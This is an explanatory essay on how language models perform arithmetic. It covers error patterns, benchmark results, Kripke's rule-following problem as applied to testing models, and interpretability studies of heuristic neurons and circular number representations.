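Multiplication errors follow different patterns. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications, ranging from single-digit problems to three-digit numbers times four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained only the problem and an equals sign, and the models could write at most ten tokens, which left almost no room for intermediate steps.

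One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4% of the answers right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. The size of an error depends a great deal on which digits are wrong, so this low average may not reflect a good sense of size. For example, the product of 47 and 68 is 3,196, and an answer of 3,176 has a wrong tens digit but is only 0.6% too low.

In this invented mistake, 7 and 9 are both odd, and Bolton and colleagues were surprised to find that wrong digits usually match the correct ones in this way. Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong, and 92.7% of the wrong digits were odd when the correct digit was odd and even when it was even. Choosing a wrong digit at random would produce a match only 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits match. Missing a carry of 1 can't explain the pattern, since it changes the digit by one and so switches it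 between odd and even. Bolton and colleagues suspect that the network tracks the digit itself less reliably than whether it is odd or even.

The pattern was weaker in the units column, where 89.8% of wrong digits matched, compared with 79.1% expected by chance. Chance is that high because three quarters of all products are even and the model's answers also tend to be even. The pattern disappeared in the leading columns of the longest products. Most errors there were off by one (64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands), which looks more like trouble with carries. Bolton and colleagues also applied the noisy-rounding explanation of addition errors to two-digit multiplications, but it fit worse than a constant error rate.

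| Model | Developer | Products correct | Wrong tens digits that matched in being odd or even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Alibaba | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Alibaba | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Alibaba | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Google | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Meta | 25.0% | 45.2% |

The Llama and Gemma models didn't show this pattern. Llama reads up to three digits as one token, but the pattern didn't appear even when spaces between the digits gave each its own token. Bolton and colleagues think these two models may be too inaccurate for a pattern to show. Gemma got only 2.6% of the products of two three-digit numbers right, so many of its answers may be close to guesses. The pattern is striking in Qwen3.5-2B, but it shouldn't be treated as a fact about language models in general. Even the slightly more accurate Qwen3.5-0.8B shows it only weakly.

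Wrong answers can also be far off. Loeber, in *Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4*, asked GPT-4 to multiply 37, 37, 47, 47 and 127. The answer is 384,063,367, but GPT-4 gave 1,213,787,489, more than three times too much. Loeber also had GPT-4 add 24 numbers between 812,300 and 812,400. Its wrong totals were off by either about 0.2% or about 16.67%, which Loeber took as a sign that GPT-4 handled such sums in two different ways. The larger error may have a simpler explanation. The numbers are nearly equal and four is 16.67% of 24, so GPT-4 could have made an error of this size by leaving out four numbers, even if it added the rest well.

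### How much depends on "just the answer"

A model that writes only the answer must compute the leading digit in a single forward pass, even if that digit depends on many carries. Writing intermediate steps first gives it many more passes. A low score under the instruction "Write just the answer" therefore shows that a model can't reliably add in this format, but doesn't show whether it could carry out the method if it wrote down the steps.

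Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts and found none that made the models much more accurate. They argue that an intelligent system's answers shouldn't depend on how someone phrases the question. That is a fair point about phrasing, but giving a model room for working also changes how much computation it can do before it writes a digit. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can also write hidden working before they reply, and the experiment didn't set how much of it they did. Their errors may come partly from the hidden working and partly from answering without any.

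Smaller changes in the setup also affect accuracy. In Loeber's first small sample, GPT-4 got 70% of sums of two large numbers right. Loeber then set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks among likely tokens, to zero. Accuracy on 400 sums was 93.5%, and it rose to 97.5% when the prompt urged the model to use its best technique. In most of the remaining errors, the thousands digit was one too low.

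*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) directly measured the effect of extra working in newer models. Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on 44 kinds of basic number problem, including arithmetic, comparing numbers and converting between formats. On the longer inputs, GPT-5.4 got 40.2% right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 50.0%. Gemini 3 got 63.4% with its thinking set to the minimum and 85.0% with it set to high, which used about 6,000 tokens of thinking per question. On the shorter inputs, the extra thinking lowered Gemini 3's score from 92.5% to 86.4%. At the minimum setting, Gemini 3 still wrote 169 tokens per reply on average, more than most bare answers need, so even that setting wasn't a pure test of answering without working.

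### The models of late 2026

The systems in *AI-rithmetic* are no longer the strongest, and results in this area date quickly, most clearly for multiplication. In May 2025, the GitHub user sanand0 tested 67 models on seven products in *LLM Mental Math* (2025), and none solved the hardest, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all seven right five times out of five. The improvement on the hardest product may be smaller than it looks, because the earlier answer key contained a rounded value and a correct answer could have been marked wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (April 2026) reports that frontier models got more than half of their multiplications right up to eight digits, but that every model it tested failed at 15 digits.

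That was out of date by the end of October. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten language models 220 sums and products, 20 at each length, as a comparison for a new system. The prompt asked for the exact integer. The leading models ran at a high reasoning setting and could write up to 32,768 tokens, with no calculator or other tool mentioned in the setup. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. The table shows results on the longest problems and includes OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b for contrast.

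| Problems (20 of each) | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-digit sums | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 300-digit sums | 18 | 19 | 18 | 0 |
| 1,000-digit sums | 19 | 17 | 9 | 0 |
| 15-digit products | 20 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| 20-digit products | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3 |

The three leading models made no mistakes on the 120 products or on sums of up to 100 digits. These results are very different from those in *AI-rithmetic*, but the two tests aren't directly comparable, because Mohsenvand's models had ample room for working and weren't told to write just the answer. The samples are also small. A model that gets 20 out of 20 right could still have a true error rate of up to about 14%, and one that gets 120 out of 120 right could have a rate of up to about 2.5%.

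Many of the failures in Mohsenvand's test occurred because the model used up its tokens before finishing. This was the case for nine of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 errors and most of the errors of the downloadable models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 always finished well within the limit, and their wrong answers had the same form as their right ones. A 1,000-digit sum contains about 190 close carries, so if these were the only source of error, GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 19 out of 20 would mean a failure rate of roughly one in 4,000 per close carry. But the two models' wrong answers differed from the correct ones in as few as one digit and as many as 637. In a random sum, one missed carry rarely changes more than a digit or two, whereas skipping or repeating a digit while copying a long number can spoil everything that follows.

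## How could one tell whether a model has learned the rule?

GPT-6.1 Sol's 19 correct answers to 20 sums of 1,000 digits are good evidence that it has some general method, but many different methods could have produced the same answers. Philosophers have raised the same problem about people. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules, uses a sum as its main example.

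### Kripke's sceptic

Imagine a man who has done many sums in his life but has never added a number as large as 57. When someone asks him for 68 + 57, he answers 125. A sceptic objects that he should have said 5. According to her, he has always used the word "plus" for a function that Kripke calls quus:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

All his past sums fit quus exactly as well as they fit addition. Kripke calls the sceptic's suggestion "absolutely wild". But it is logically possible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, so some fact about the man ought to refute it. The sceptic asks what, in everything he has ever thought or done, makes it true that he meant addition. She accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 and lets him recall all of his past.

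He might reply that he learned a method, not a list of answers. He adds column by column and carries when a column reaches ten, which gives 125. But he has carried in only finitely many sums, all with numbers below 57. The sceptic can say that by "carry" he meant one thing for those numbers and another for larger ones. If he explains what he means by "carry", she can reinterpret the words of his explanation in the same way.

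The number 57 is arbitrary. Everyone has a largest number they have added, and every language model has a largest sum in its training text. On this basis, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. They treat the training text as the model's past use of "plus" and argue that success on new test questions only adds to the list of past cases.

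However, the argument doesn't count against models in particular, because if it shows that no model has learned addition, it also shows that no person has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and he didn't endorse the argument. He presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him. The argument is still useful to testers, because training could realistically produce a mild version of quus, such as a rule that starts writing a leading 1 at 999 instead of 1,000.

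### Dispositions, simplicity and correction

The most popular reply to Kripke appeals to dispositions. On this view, a person means addition because he would give the sum if asked, even for numbers nobody has asked him to add yet. The idea suits language models well. A model's parameters stay the same after training, and if the program running it always picks the most likely token, the model has one definite answer to every sum that fits into its input.

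But dispositions include mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a woman who systematically forgets to carry and so answers 28 for 19 + 19. If her dispositions settle what she means by "plus", then she means some other function, for which 28 is correct, and she never makes a mistake. Likewise, a model that answers 704 for 478 + 326 would be computing some other function perfectly. Kripke objects more generally that a disposition only describes what someone will answer, whereas meaning addition by "plus" determines what they should answer.

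The man's dispositions are also finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, so his dispositions fit both addition and a rule that differs from it only for those numbers. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri as well, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian, another philosopher, answered that the glass could stay the same on Alpha Centauri, but the man would need a vastly larger brain to do such sums. With such a brain he could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we wouldn't call that one of his present abilities.

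Other philosophers appeal to simplicity. David Lewis argued in 1983 that quaddition is a less natural thing to intend than addition, because quadding means doing something different when the numbers get big. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Kripke and Crispin Wright object that people know what they mean by "plus" without working out which hypothesis best explains their past answers.

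That second objection doesn't apply to a tester, who does have to infer the model's method from its answers. But simplicity is still a risky guide, because the rule that looks simplest to a person may not be the easiest for a network to learn.

Kripke, again on Wittgenstein's behalf, proposes giving up the search for a fact about the individual. A community says that someone means addition when his answers agree with theirs often enough and his mistakes are of an ordinary kind. This practice is useful because customers who want five apples need to know which grocers count as they do. Critics such as Boghossian reply that agreeing with a practice is itself following a rule. The sceptic can ask what makes an answer agree with the practice, so the proposal still relies on the kind of fact Kripke stopped looking for.

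Barman and colleagues add that a speaker is continually corrected, whereas a model under test is only compared with a benchmark, which they describe as a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest, because developers correct models throughout training and use the models' failures to train the next version. They make a stronger point when they argue that a community's practice settles which answer is correct but doesn't explain what ability produces it.

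In daily life, people rely on tests without waiting for philosophers to agree on this question. Schools give children exams, and manufacturers test their chips. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* says this testing provides an operational guarantee rather than a philosophical one. Researchers have tried to design tests that models cannot pass with a high score alone.

### Adding the same numbers in the other order

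Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested 12 leading models and a range of smaller or retrained ones. They generated 100,000 sums of two numbers between 0 and 2⁶⁴, a twenty-digit number, and included each sum in both orders. The 12 models got between 73.8% and 99.8% right. Yan and colleagues reasoned that a model with a true grasp of addition should also treat A + B and B + A alike, never become more accurate as numbers get longer, and cope when new symbols replace the digits.

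According to the abstract, models violated the first requirement, commutativity, in up to 20% of cases. The detailed results for three small models range from 15% to 27%. A violation here means that the model got A + B right but B + A wrong in at least half of its attempts. The last column of the table below gives a rough estimate of how often this would happen if a model's errors on the two orders were unrelated, calculated by multiplying the share of right answers by the share of wrong ones.

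| Model | Sums correct | A + B right, B + A wrong | Expected from unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.0% | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 26.6% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 23.8% | 22.1% |

The match is close, so these violations show little except that the models get many sums wrong. A person who knows long addition but makes random mistakes would produce them too.

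In a stricter version of the test, Yan and colleagues had models answer each sum ten times with some randomness, and counted the pairs of numbers that a model added correctly every time in one order and incorrectly every time in the other. Llama 3.3 70B did this on 1,771 of 50,000 pairs, or 3.5%, and Qwen2.5 72B on 25. Random slips can't explain 1,771 such pairs. Something in how Llama 3.3 handles a sum depends on which number comes first, whereas the order makes no difference in a clean column-by-column procedure.

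Passing the test would prove much less than failing it. Quus is commutative, and so is the heuristic that decides on a carry by looking one column to the right. Both always give the same answer for A + B and B + A, even when that answer is wrong.

On the second requirement, Yan and colleagues found that many models became less accurate at four to six digits and then recovered at eight to ten. They take this as a sign that the models use different tricks for different lengths. But a model with a single sound method could show the same pattern if its tokenizer split numbers of some lengths more neatly than others, as GPT-5's does.

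### New symbols for the digits

To test the last of the three requirements, Yan and colleagues replaced the digits 0 to 9 with letters. In one of their ten codes, the letters are, in order, u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c, so 478 + 356 = 834 becomes hyr + ive = rih. The prompt included a complete table of single-letter sums, such as r + e = dh for 8 + 6 = 14, instructions for adding column by column, and two worked examples.

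| Model | Correct with digits | Correct with letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with thinking | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2% | 27.2% |

The abstract puts accuracy with symbols at 7.5% or less, which is wrong for most models in this table and badly wrong for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models that do best with letters are reasoning models. DeepSeek made the last model in the table by training a Llama model on reasoning steps from its own model, R1. It is less accurate than Llama 3.3 with digits but almost seven times as accurate with letters.

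Yan and colleagues conclude that models match patterns in familiar digits and have no abstract rule. But a network could have an exact procedure that works on only one way of writing numbers. A pocket calculator has such a procedure, and it would score zero with letters. The prompt supplied everything needed to work out the answer, so a model that failed had failed to carry out written instructions in a strange notation. It might still have had a good method for digits that the instructions never engaged. Tokenization may have added to the difficulty, since a tokenizer can split a string like "hyr" in unpredictable places.

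Their training experiments suggest that notation was a large part of the problem. Qwen2.5 7B got 29.1% of letter sums right when the numbers had one to three digits. After training on letter sums, it got 96.9% right, close to its score with ordinary digits. The trained model's accuracy fell to 69.4% at four to six digits and 1.2% at ten to twelve, so practice made the notation familiar without producing a method that worked for long numbers. Training on ordinary sums didn't help with letters at all.

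Another experiment used ordinary digits with their meanings swapped, so that a 0 might stand for 1. Qwen2.5 7B got only 1.3% of the sums of up to three digits right, far fewer than with letters. The digits were familiar, but their old meanings got in the way. The result supports Yan and colleagues in one respect, because it shows that the model's ability depends closely on particular digits. A model with a general rule and a separate step for reading the digits should have done better.

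Success on this test is therefore stronger evidence than failure. A model may fail because of the notation, but it is hard to explain how one could succeed without a general procedure, because no training text contains long sums in a code that Yan and colleagues had just invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56% on sums with up to twenty digits, which is better evidence that a model can follow the rule than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 7.5% is that a model can't.

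### Other number bases

Changing the number base keeps most of the notation but slightly alters the rule. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. In this base, 478 + 356 = 845. The units add up to fourteen, which is one nine and five left over, so the adder writes 5 and carries 1. Someone who understands why columns carry at ten should be able to add in base 9.

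In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2 on two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. Accuracy was much lower than in base 10, in some cases falling from nearly perfect to nearly zero. To check that the models had understood the instructions, they also asked which number follows a given one (in base 9, 40 follows 38). GPT-4 usually answered correctly but still did much worse at adding. Showing it up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

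A decimal calculator would also fail this test, so the drop alone doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked a rule for base 10. Wu and colleagues also concede that the bases may differ in difficulty, because base 11 needs an extra digit and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. Their strongest evidence, which neither objection explains, is that all four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Bases 9 and 11 are the closest to ordinary arithmetic, but bases 8 and 16 are much more common in text because programmers use them. If difficulty were the cause, base 16, with six extra digits, should have been the worst. Instead, accuracy was higher in the bases that appear more often in text, as one would expect if the models' ability in each base came from examples of that base.

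Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum, and they didn't conclude that the models were only reciting. Models that were better in base 10 also tended to be better in other bases, which suggests that some of the ability transfers. The researchers expect that people would also do worse in an unfamiliar base when hurried, but not when given plenty of time.

Later models write out more of their working and do far better. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini solved every puzzle in a set that varied the number base. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reused Wu and colleagues' prompt and includes sample responses to 66 + 50 in base 7. In one, the model adds 6 and 5 to get eleven, which is one seven and four left over, and arrives at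 146. It then converts the original numbers to base 10, adds 48 and 35 to get 83, and confirms that 83 is 146 in base 7.

This is correct and a sensible check, but it also shows how a model can succeed in base 7 by translating into base 10, adding as usual, and translating back. Success in another base then shows that the model knows how bases work, but it does not show how the model added 48 and 35.

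Smaller reasoning models are still much weaker outside base 10. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight downloadable models on addition and multiplication problems of one to ten digits, with 32 attempts at each problem. In base 10, every model solved every addition problem at least once. In base 7, the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40% of the multiplication problems.

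A model can also have an ability but rarely use it successfully. The smallest of the eight, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, got only 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 right at the first attempt, which alone would have suggested that it didn't know the rule. But it solved 98% of them within 32 attempts. Guessing among the roughly 600 possible totals would succeed about 5% of the time in 32 tries, so the model must have had some way of adding in base 7 that it seldom carried out without a mistake.

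### Longer numbers than in training

Barman and colleagues expect a system that has learned a rule to get gradually worse on harder cases, as its memory or attention fails. If it has learned only the pattern of its examples, they expect it to fail abruptly on cases beyond those examples. To test this, they trained several small models on 50,000 additions each, up to a fixed number of digits, and then gave them longer numbers to add.

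| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct at trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lucie 7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Random slips can't account for these figures. A clerk who got 98.6% of sums right with up to 30 digits would still get well over 90% right with 32, because two more columns add only two more chances to slip. Lucie's drop to 13.6% looks much more like quus, with the break at 30 digits instead of 57.

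The failure on longer numbers could still come from something other than the rule for adding. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test two abilities at once, since a network has to track each digit's position to add the right ones. When they gave Qwen3 0.6B labels that mark each digit's column, its accuracy on numbers three to four digits longer than those in training rose from zero to 34.2%, although the labels contain nothing about carrying. Part of the collapse must therefore have come from losing track of the columns, and the network may have learned to add the digits in a column but been unable to locate the twenty-first.

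These were small networks trained only on questions and answers, so the leading models, which add numbers of several hundred digits, may not collapse in the same way. But nobody outside the companies that make those models knows how long the sums in their training data get, so a tester can't tell whether a correct 1,000-digit sum is longer than any the model was trained on.

### Stating a rule and applying it

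A pupil can recite the method of long addition and still get sums wrong. Barman and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the ability to state a method from the ability to apply it. They took 214 word problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school mathematics problems, and paired each with a new problem that has the same structure but a different story and different numbers.

In the first of one pair of problems, Janet's farm produces 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4, and sells the rest for $2 each. In the second, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 and 53 for its own use, and sells the rest for $17 each. A model first had to write the general formula for Janet's income, (a − b − c) × d. It then had to apply that formula to the laboratory, which gives (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485. In a separate run, models solved the second problem directly.

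Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 8B did almost equally well at solving the problems directly, scoring 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to find a formula and apply it, the larger model got 86.9% right and the smaller one 72.0%. Checking only the final answers would have missed most of this difference.

Barman and colleagues then made the numbers larger, up to 13 digits, and left the formulas unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B still wrote the right formula for more than 85% of the problems but got only 2.3% of the answers right, down from 59.3%. Qwen3 32B wrote 191 correct formulas with each set of numbers. It applied 181 of them correctly to the original numbers and 90 to the larger ones.

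They read this as a failure to apply an abstraction, but much of it is probably ordinary difficulty with large numbers. When Qwen3 32B had to solve the problem with the same large values but without writing a formula first, it scored 45.3%, about the same as the 43.5% it scored with its own formula. The models also had little room for working, and the Qwen models ran with their thinking mode off. The experiment does establish that a correct formula is poor evidence of correct use, since Llama 3.1 70B would have passed a test that checked only the formula.

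The repeated-addition test went further by including the rule in the prompt. The model had to add the last digits of two numbers together with the carry, write the resulting digit in front of the answer so far, and repeat this on the remaining digits until none were left. It had to record the state after every round and then give the sum. Qwen3 32B got 90% of five-digit sums and 39% of 35-digit sums right, while Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 82% to zero.

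Qwen3 32B got 90 five-digit sums right, but it recorded the procedure correctly for only 24 of them. Over all its answers, the model removed the last digits correctly in more than 99.9% of rounds. But its carry was right only 49.4% of the time, no better than if it had written the same carry in every round, and the digit it added to the answer was right only 14.2% of the time. For 55900 + 40560, it put a 0 in front of the answer in every round, which would have led to a total of 100000, but it then gave the correct sum, 96460.

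The correct total can't have come from the procedure that Qwen3 32B had just written out, so the model must have found it another way. Barman and colleagues conclude that models have not mastered recursion, the repeated application of a rule to its own result. That fairly describes how Qwen3 32B handled the rule in the prompt, but the same evidence suggests that the model had its own way of adding, which gave the right answer even though its attempt at the supplied procedure went wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether that was a rule, a set of heuristics or something else.

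Yan and colleagues saw a milder form of this conflict. When they put the school method and worked examples into the prompt, Qwen2.5 7B's score for handling carries, as judged by another language model, fell from 74.5% to an average of 45.0% across three such prompts. When the model first explained addition in its own words, the score was 72.1%. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a preference for patterns over principles, but a model that already had a working method could also do worse when told to use a different one.

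### What a test can rule out

The table compares how four systems whose workings we understand would do on these tests: a clerk who knows long addition but sometimes slips, the one-column carry heuristic, a printed table of sums up to 999, and a calculator limited to three-digit numbers.

| | Clerk | One-column heuristic | Printed table | Calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random three-digit sums | Mostly right | Mostly right | Right | Right |
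| A + B and B + A | Sometimes differ | Always agree | Always agree | Always agree |
| Sums chosen so that a carry passes through a 9 | Mostly right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Much longer numbers | More mistakes | More mistakes | No answer | No answer |
| Letters for digits | Slow but mostly right | No answer | No answer | No answer |

The clerk is the only one here who understands addition, but fails the commutativity test, which the others pass. Longer numbers distinguish the clerk from the heuristic only if someone measures how fast the mistakes increase. The sums with a carry through a 9 do distinguish them, because those are exactly the cases where the heuristic and the rule give different answers. Dalton's sums with misleading digits, which Olmo-3 often got wrong, work the same way.

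The most discriminating tests therefore target a particular rule that the model might be using instead of addition, with sums for which that rule and addition give different answers. For the rule that produces a leading 1 too early, a handful of sums that total 999 is more informative than thousands of random ones. Such a test can rule out any alternative rule that someone has thought of.

A finite test can't rule out every wrong rule. For any finite list of test sums, there is a function that equals x + y for the sums on the list and 5 for every other pair of numbers. A system that computed this function would pass the test without having learned addition. Adding sums to the list only changes which wrong function would pass, which is also why examples alone can't identify every computable function. György and colleagues succeed with small sets of well-chosen examples because they limit the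 possible rules in advance.

*Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* observes that a nine-year-old who multiplies four-digit numbers perfectly passes the exam, and nobody goes on to ask for six digits times eight. OpenAI's o1-mini could also multiply four-digit numbers perfectly, but it got only 69.2% of the products of six-digit and eight-digit numbers right. It is fair to give the model this harder test because less is known in advance about how it might go wrong. Teachers know from long experience which wrong rules children pick up, such as forgetting to carry, and school exams catch them. But networks can learn to add numbers of up to 30 digits and then fail at 32, which no child does, so an exam that is good enough for a child can fail to show that a model has learned the wrong rule.

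The printed table and the calculator give identical answers in every row, although only the calculator adds. Asking them for sums cannot distinguish them, but inspecting how they work would immediately show the difference. Kripke's sceptic would still object, since Kripke also rejected the idea that a person means addition by being a machine whose operations embody it. For someone who only wants to know which sums a model will get wrong, inspecting its inner workings is useful because it can reveal rules other than addition that the model might be following and that nobody had thought to test for.

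## What happens inside a model when it adds two numbers?

Researchers can record every number a language model computes while it works on a sum, change some of them, and run the sum again. This requires the model's parameters, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep private for their leading models, so most studies use smaller models that anyone can download. Most studies also use numbers small enough for the answer to fit into one token, so that the model has to finish the sum in a single forward pass.

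### Reading and changing activations

At each position in the text, a transformer keeps an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that represents the network's internal state there. Each layer adds to this list in two ways. Attention copies information from other positions, and a set of neurons then processes each position separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the activation to determine how strongly it fires, then adds its own fixed list of numbers, scaled by that strength, to the activation. After the last layer, the network converts the activation into a score for every token, which sets that token's probability. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which appears in several of these studies, has 32 layers with about 14,000 neurons each.

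A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity from another model's activations. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read the answer to a problem from Llama 3 8B's activations, out of 1,000 possible answers. The probes were accurate only at the last position, after the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onward.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. If an activation contains both 226 and 68, a flexible enough probe could do the subtraction itself. Similar activations can also mislead researchers. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) points out that two activations may look alike only because the model is about to write the same digit in both cases.

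To find out what the network uses, researchers change an activation and observe the output, which is called a causal intervention. They can set a neuron to zero, for instance, or to its average value. If accuracy falls, the network relies on that neuron, but the drop doesn't show what the neuron does. Swapping activations between problems is more informative. A researcher can record part of an activation while the model works on 21 + 17, insert it into a run on 226 − 68, and see whether the answer changes from 158 to 38. If the model gives exactly the wrong answer that the researcher predicted, that is good evidence of what the swapped part represents.

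### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues used swaps to locate the parts of four models that do arithmetic. The models were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The researchers used short problems, such as 226 − 68, and kept only those the model got right. A few attention components copied the two numbers and the operation to the last position, where neurons in the middle and late layers produced the answer. The researchers then swapped neurons one at a time. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the right answers when the researchers held the rest at their average values.

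The researchers plotted how strongly each of these neurons fired for every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 fired for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons fired when the first number was even, when the answer left a certain remainder, or when the digits fitted some pattern. A program then compared the problems on which each neuron fired most with the problems that fitted a proposed pattern, and gave the neuron that pattern's label if the overlap reached 60%. This method labelled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

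None of these neurons settles the answer alone. The neuron for 150 to 180 raises the scores of 31 numbers. Suppose that a second neuron raises every number ending in 8, and a third raises those from 140 to 160. Only 158 gets all three increases, so it comes out ahead. (The second and third neurons are invented for this example.)

When the researchers removed all the neurons with one label, accuracy on the problems that fitted the label fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. It didn't drop to zero, partly because each problem engages several kinds of neuron and the others still pushed the model towards the right answer. Removing neurons of all the kinds relevant to a problem lowered accuracy far more than removing equally many irrelevant ones. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The same happened in copies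 of Pythia saved earlier in its training, back to the first one that was good at arithmetic. Pythia therefore shows no sign of the late switch from memorised answers to an algorithm that occurred in some toy networks.

Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong engaged more neurons on average, though the researchers had expected that they might engage too few. On those problems, the neurons' combined effect on the right answer's score was slightly weaker. Some neurons didn't fire on problems that fitted their pattern, or raised the right answer's score only a little.

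Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. This describes well how the neurons' effects add up, but it doesn't explain how a neuron comes to fire when the answer lies between 150 and 180, since something must already have combined 226 with 68. They found that neurons responding to just one of the numbers often supply information to later neurons, but they didn't trace how the later neurons combine it. They also acknowledge that the labels are human categories, and a neuron that overlaps with a category by 60% may be doing something else.

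### Numbers as positions on circles

Other researchers started from the way models represent numbers. If a clock had ten positions instead of twelve, its hand would return to the top at 10, 20 and so on, so its position would record only the last digit of a count. Language models place a number on several circles like this at once, each with a different number of positions. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an explainer from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, uses 17 as its example. The number 17 is at position 1 on a circle with two positions, 2 on a circle with five, 7 on a circle with ten, and 17 on a circle with a hundred. Each position is the remainder after dividing 17 by the number of positions, which researchers call the circle's period. They call the whole representation Fourier features.

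A network can store a position on a circle as two coordinates. For a number n and a period T, these are

cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T)

Adding on a circle means turning. To add 8 to 6, the hand starts at 6 and turns by the angle that belongs to 8. A network that has only the coordinates can find the new position with two identities from school trigonometry, in which a and b are the angles of the two numbers:

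cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

On the circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288 degrees. Their coordinates are (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The first identity gives −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81, and the second gives −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59. The point with these coordinates is at 144 degrees, four steps from the top, which matches the last digit of 6 + 8 = 14. The hand has also passed the top once. That full turn is the 1 carried in long addition, but the final position on this circle doesn't show it, so it has to come from a larger circle.

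In principle, a circle with period 100 can represent every answer below 100. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small inaccuracy could turn 17 into 16 or 18. On the circle with period 2, odd and even numbers are on opposite sides, which makes 17 easy to tell from 16 and 18. Goodfire suggests that this is why models use small circles as well as large ones, but calls it something of an open question.

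Researchers first found addition by rotation in small networks trained on modular addition, which is addition on a single circle. Zhou, Fu and colleagues then found circles in language models (*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, 2024). They mainly studied GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers, after training it further on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of new sums right. They read off the answer the model would have given after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was rarely correct but often within 10 of the right one. For 15 + 93, layer 33 then raised the scores of all even numbers, and layer 45 sorted the candidate answers by their last digit.

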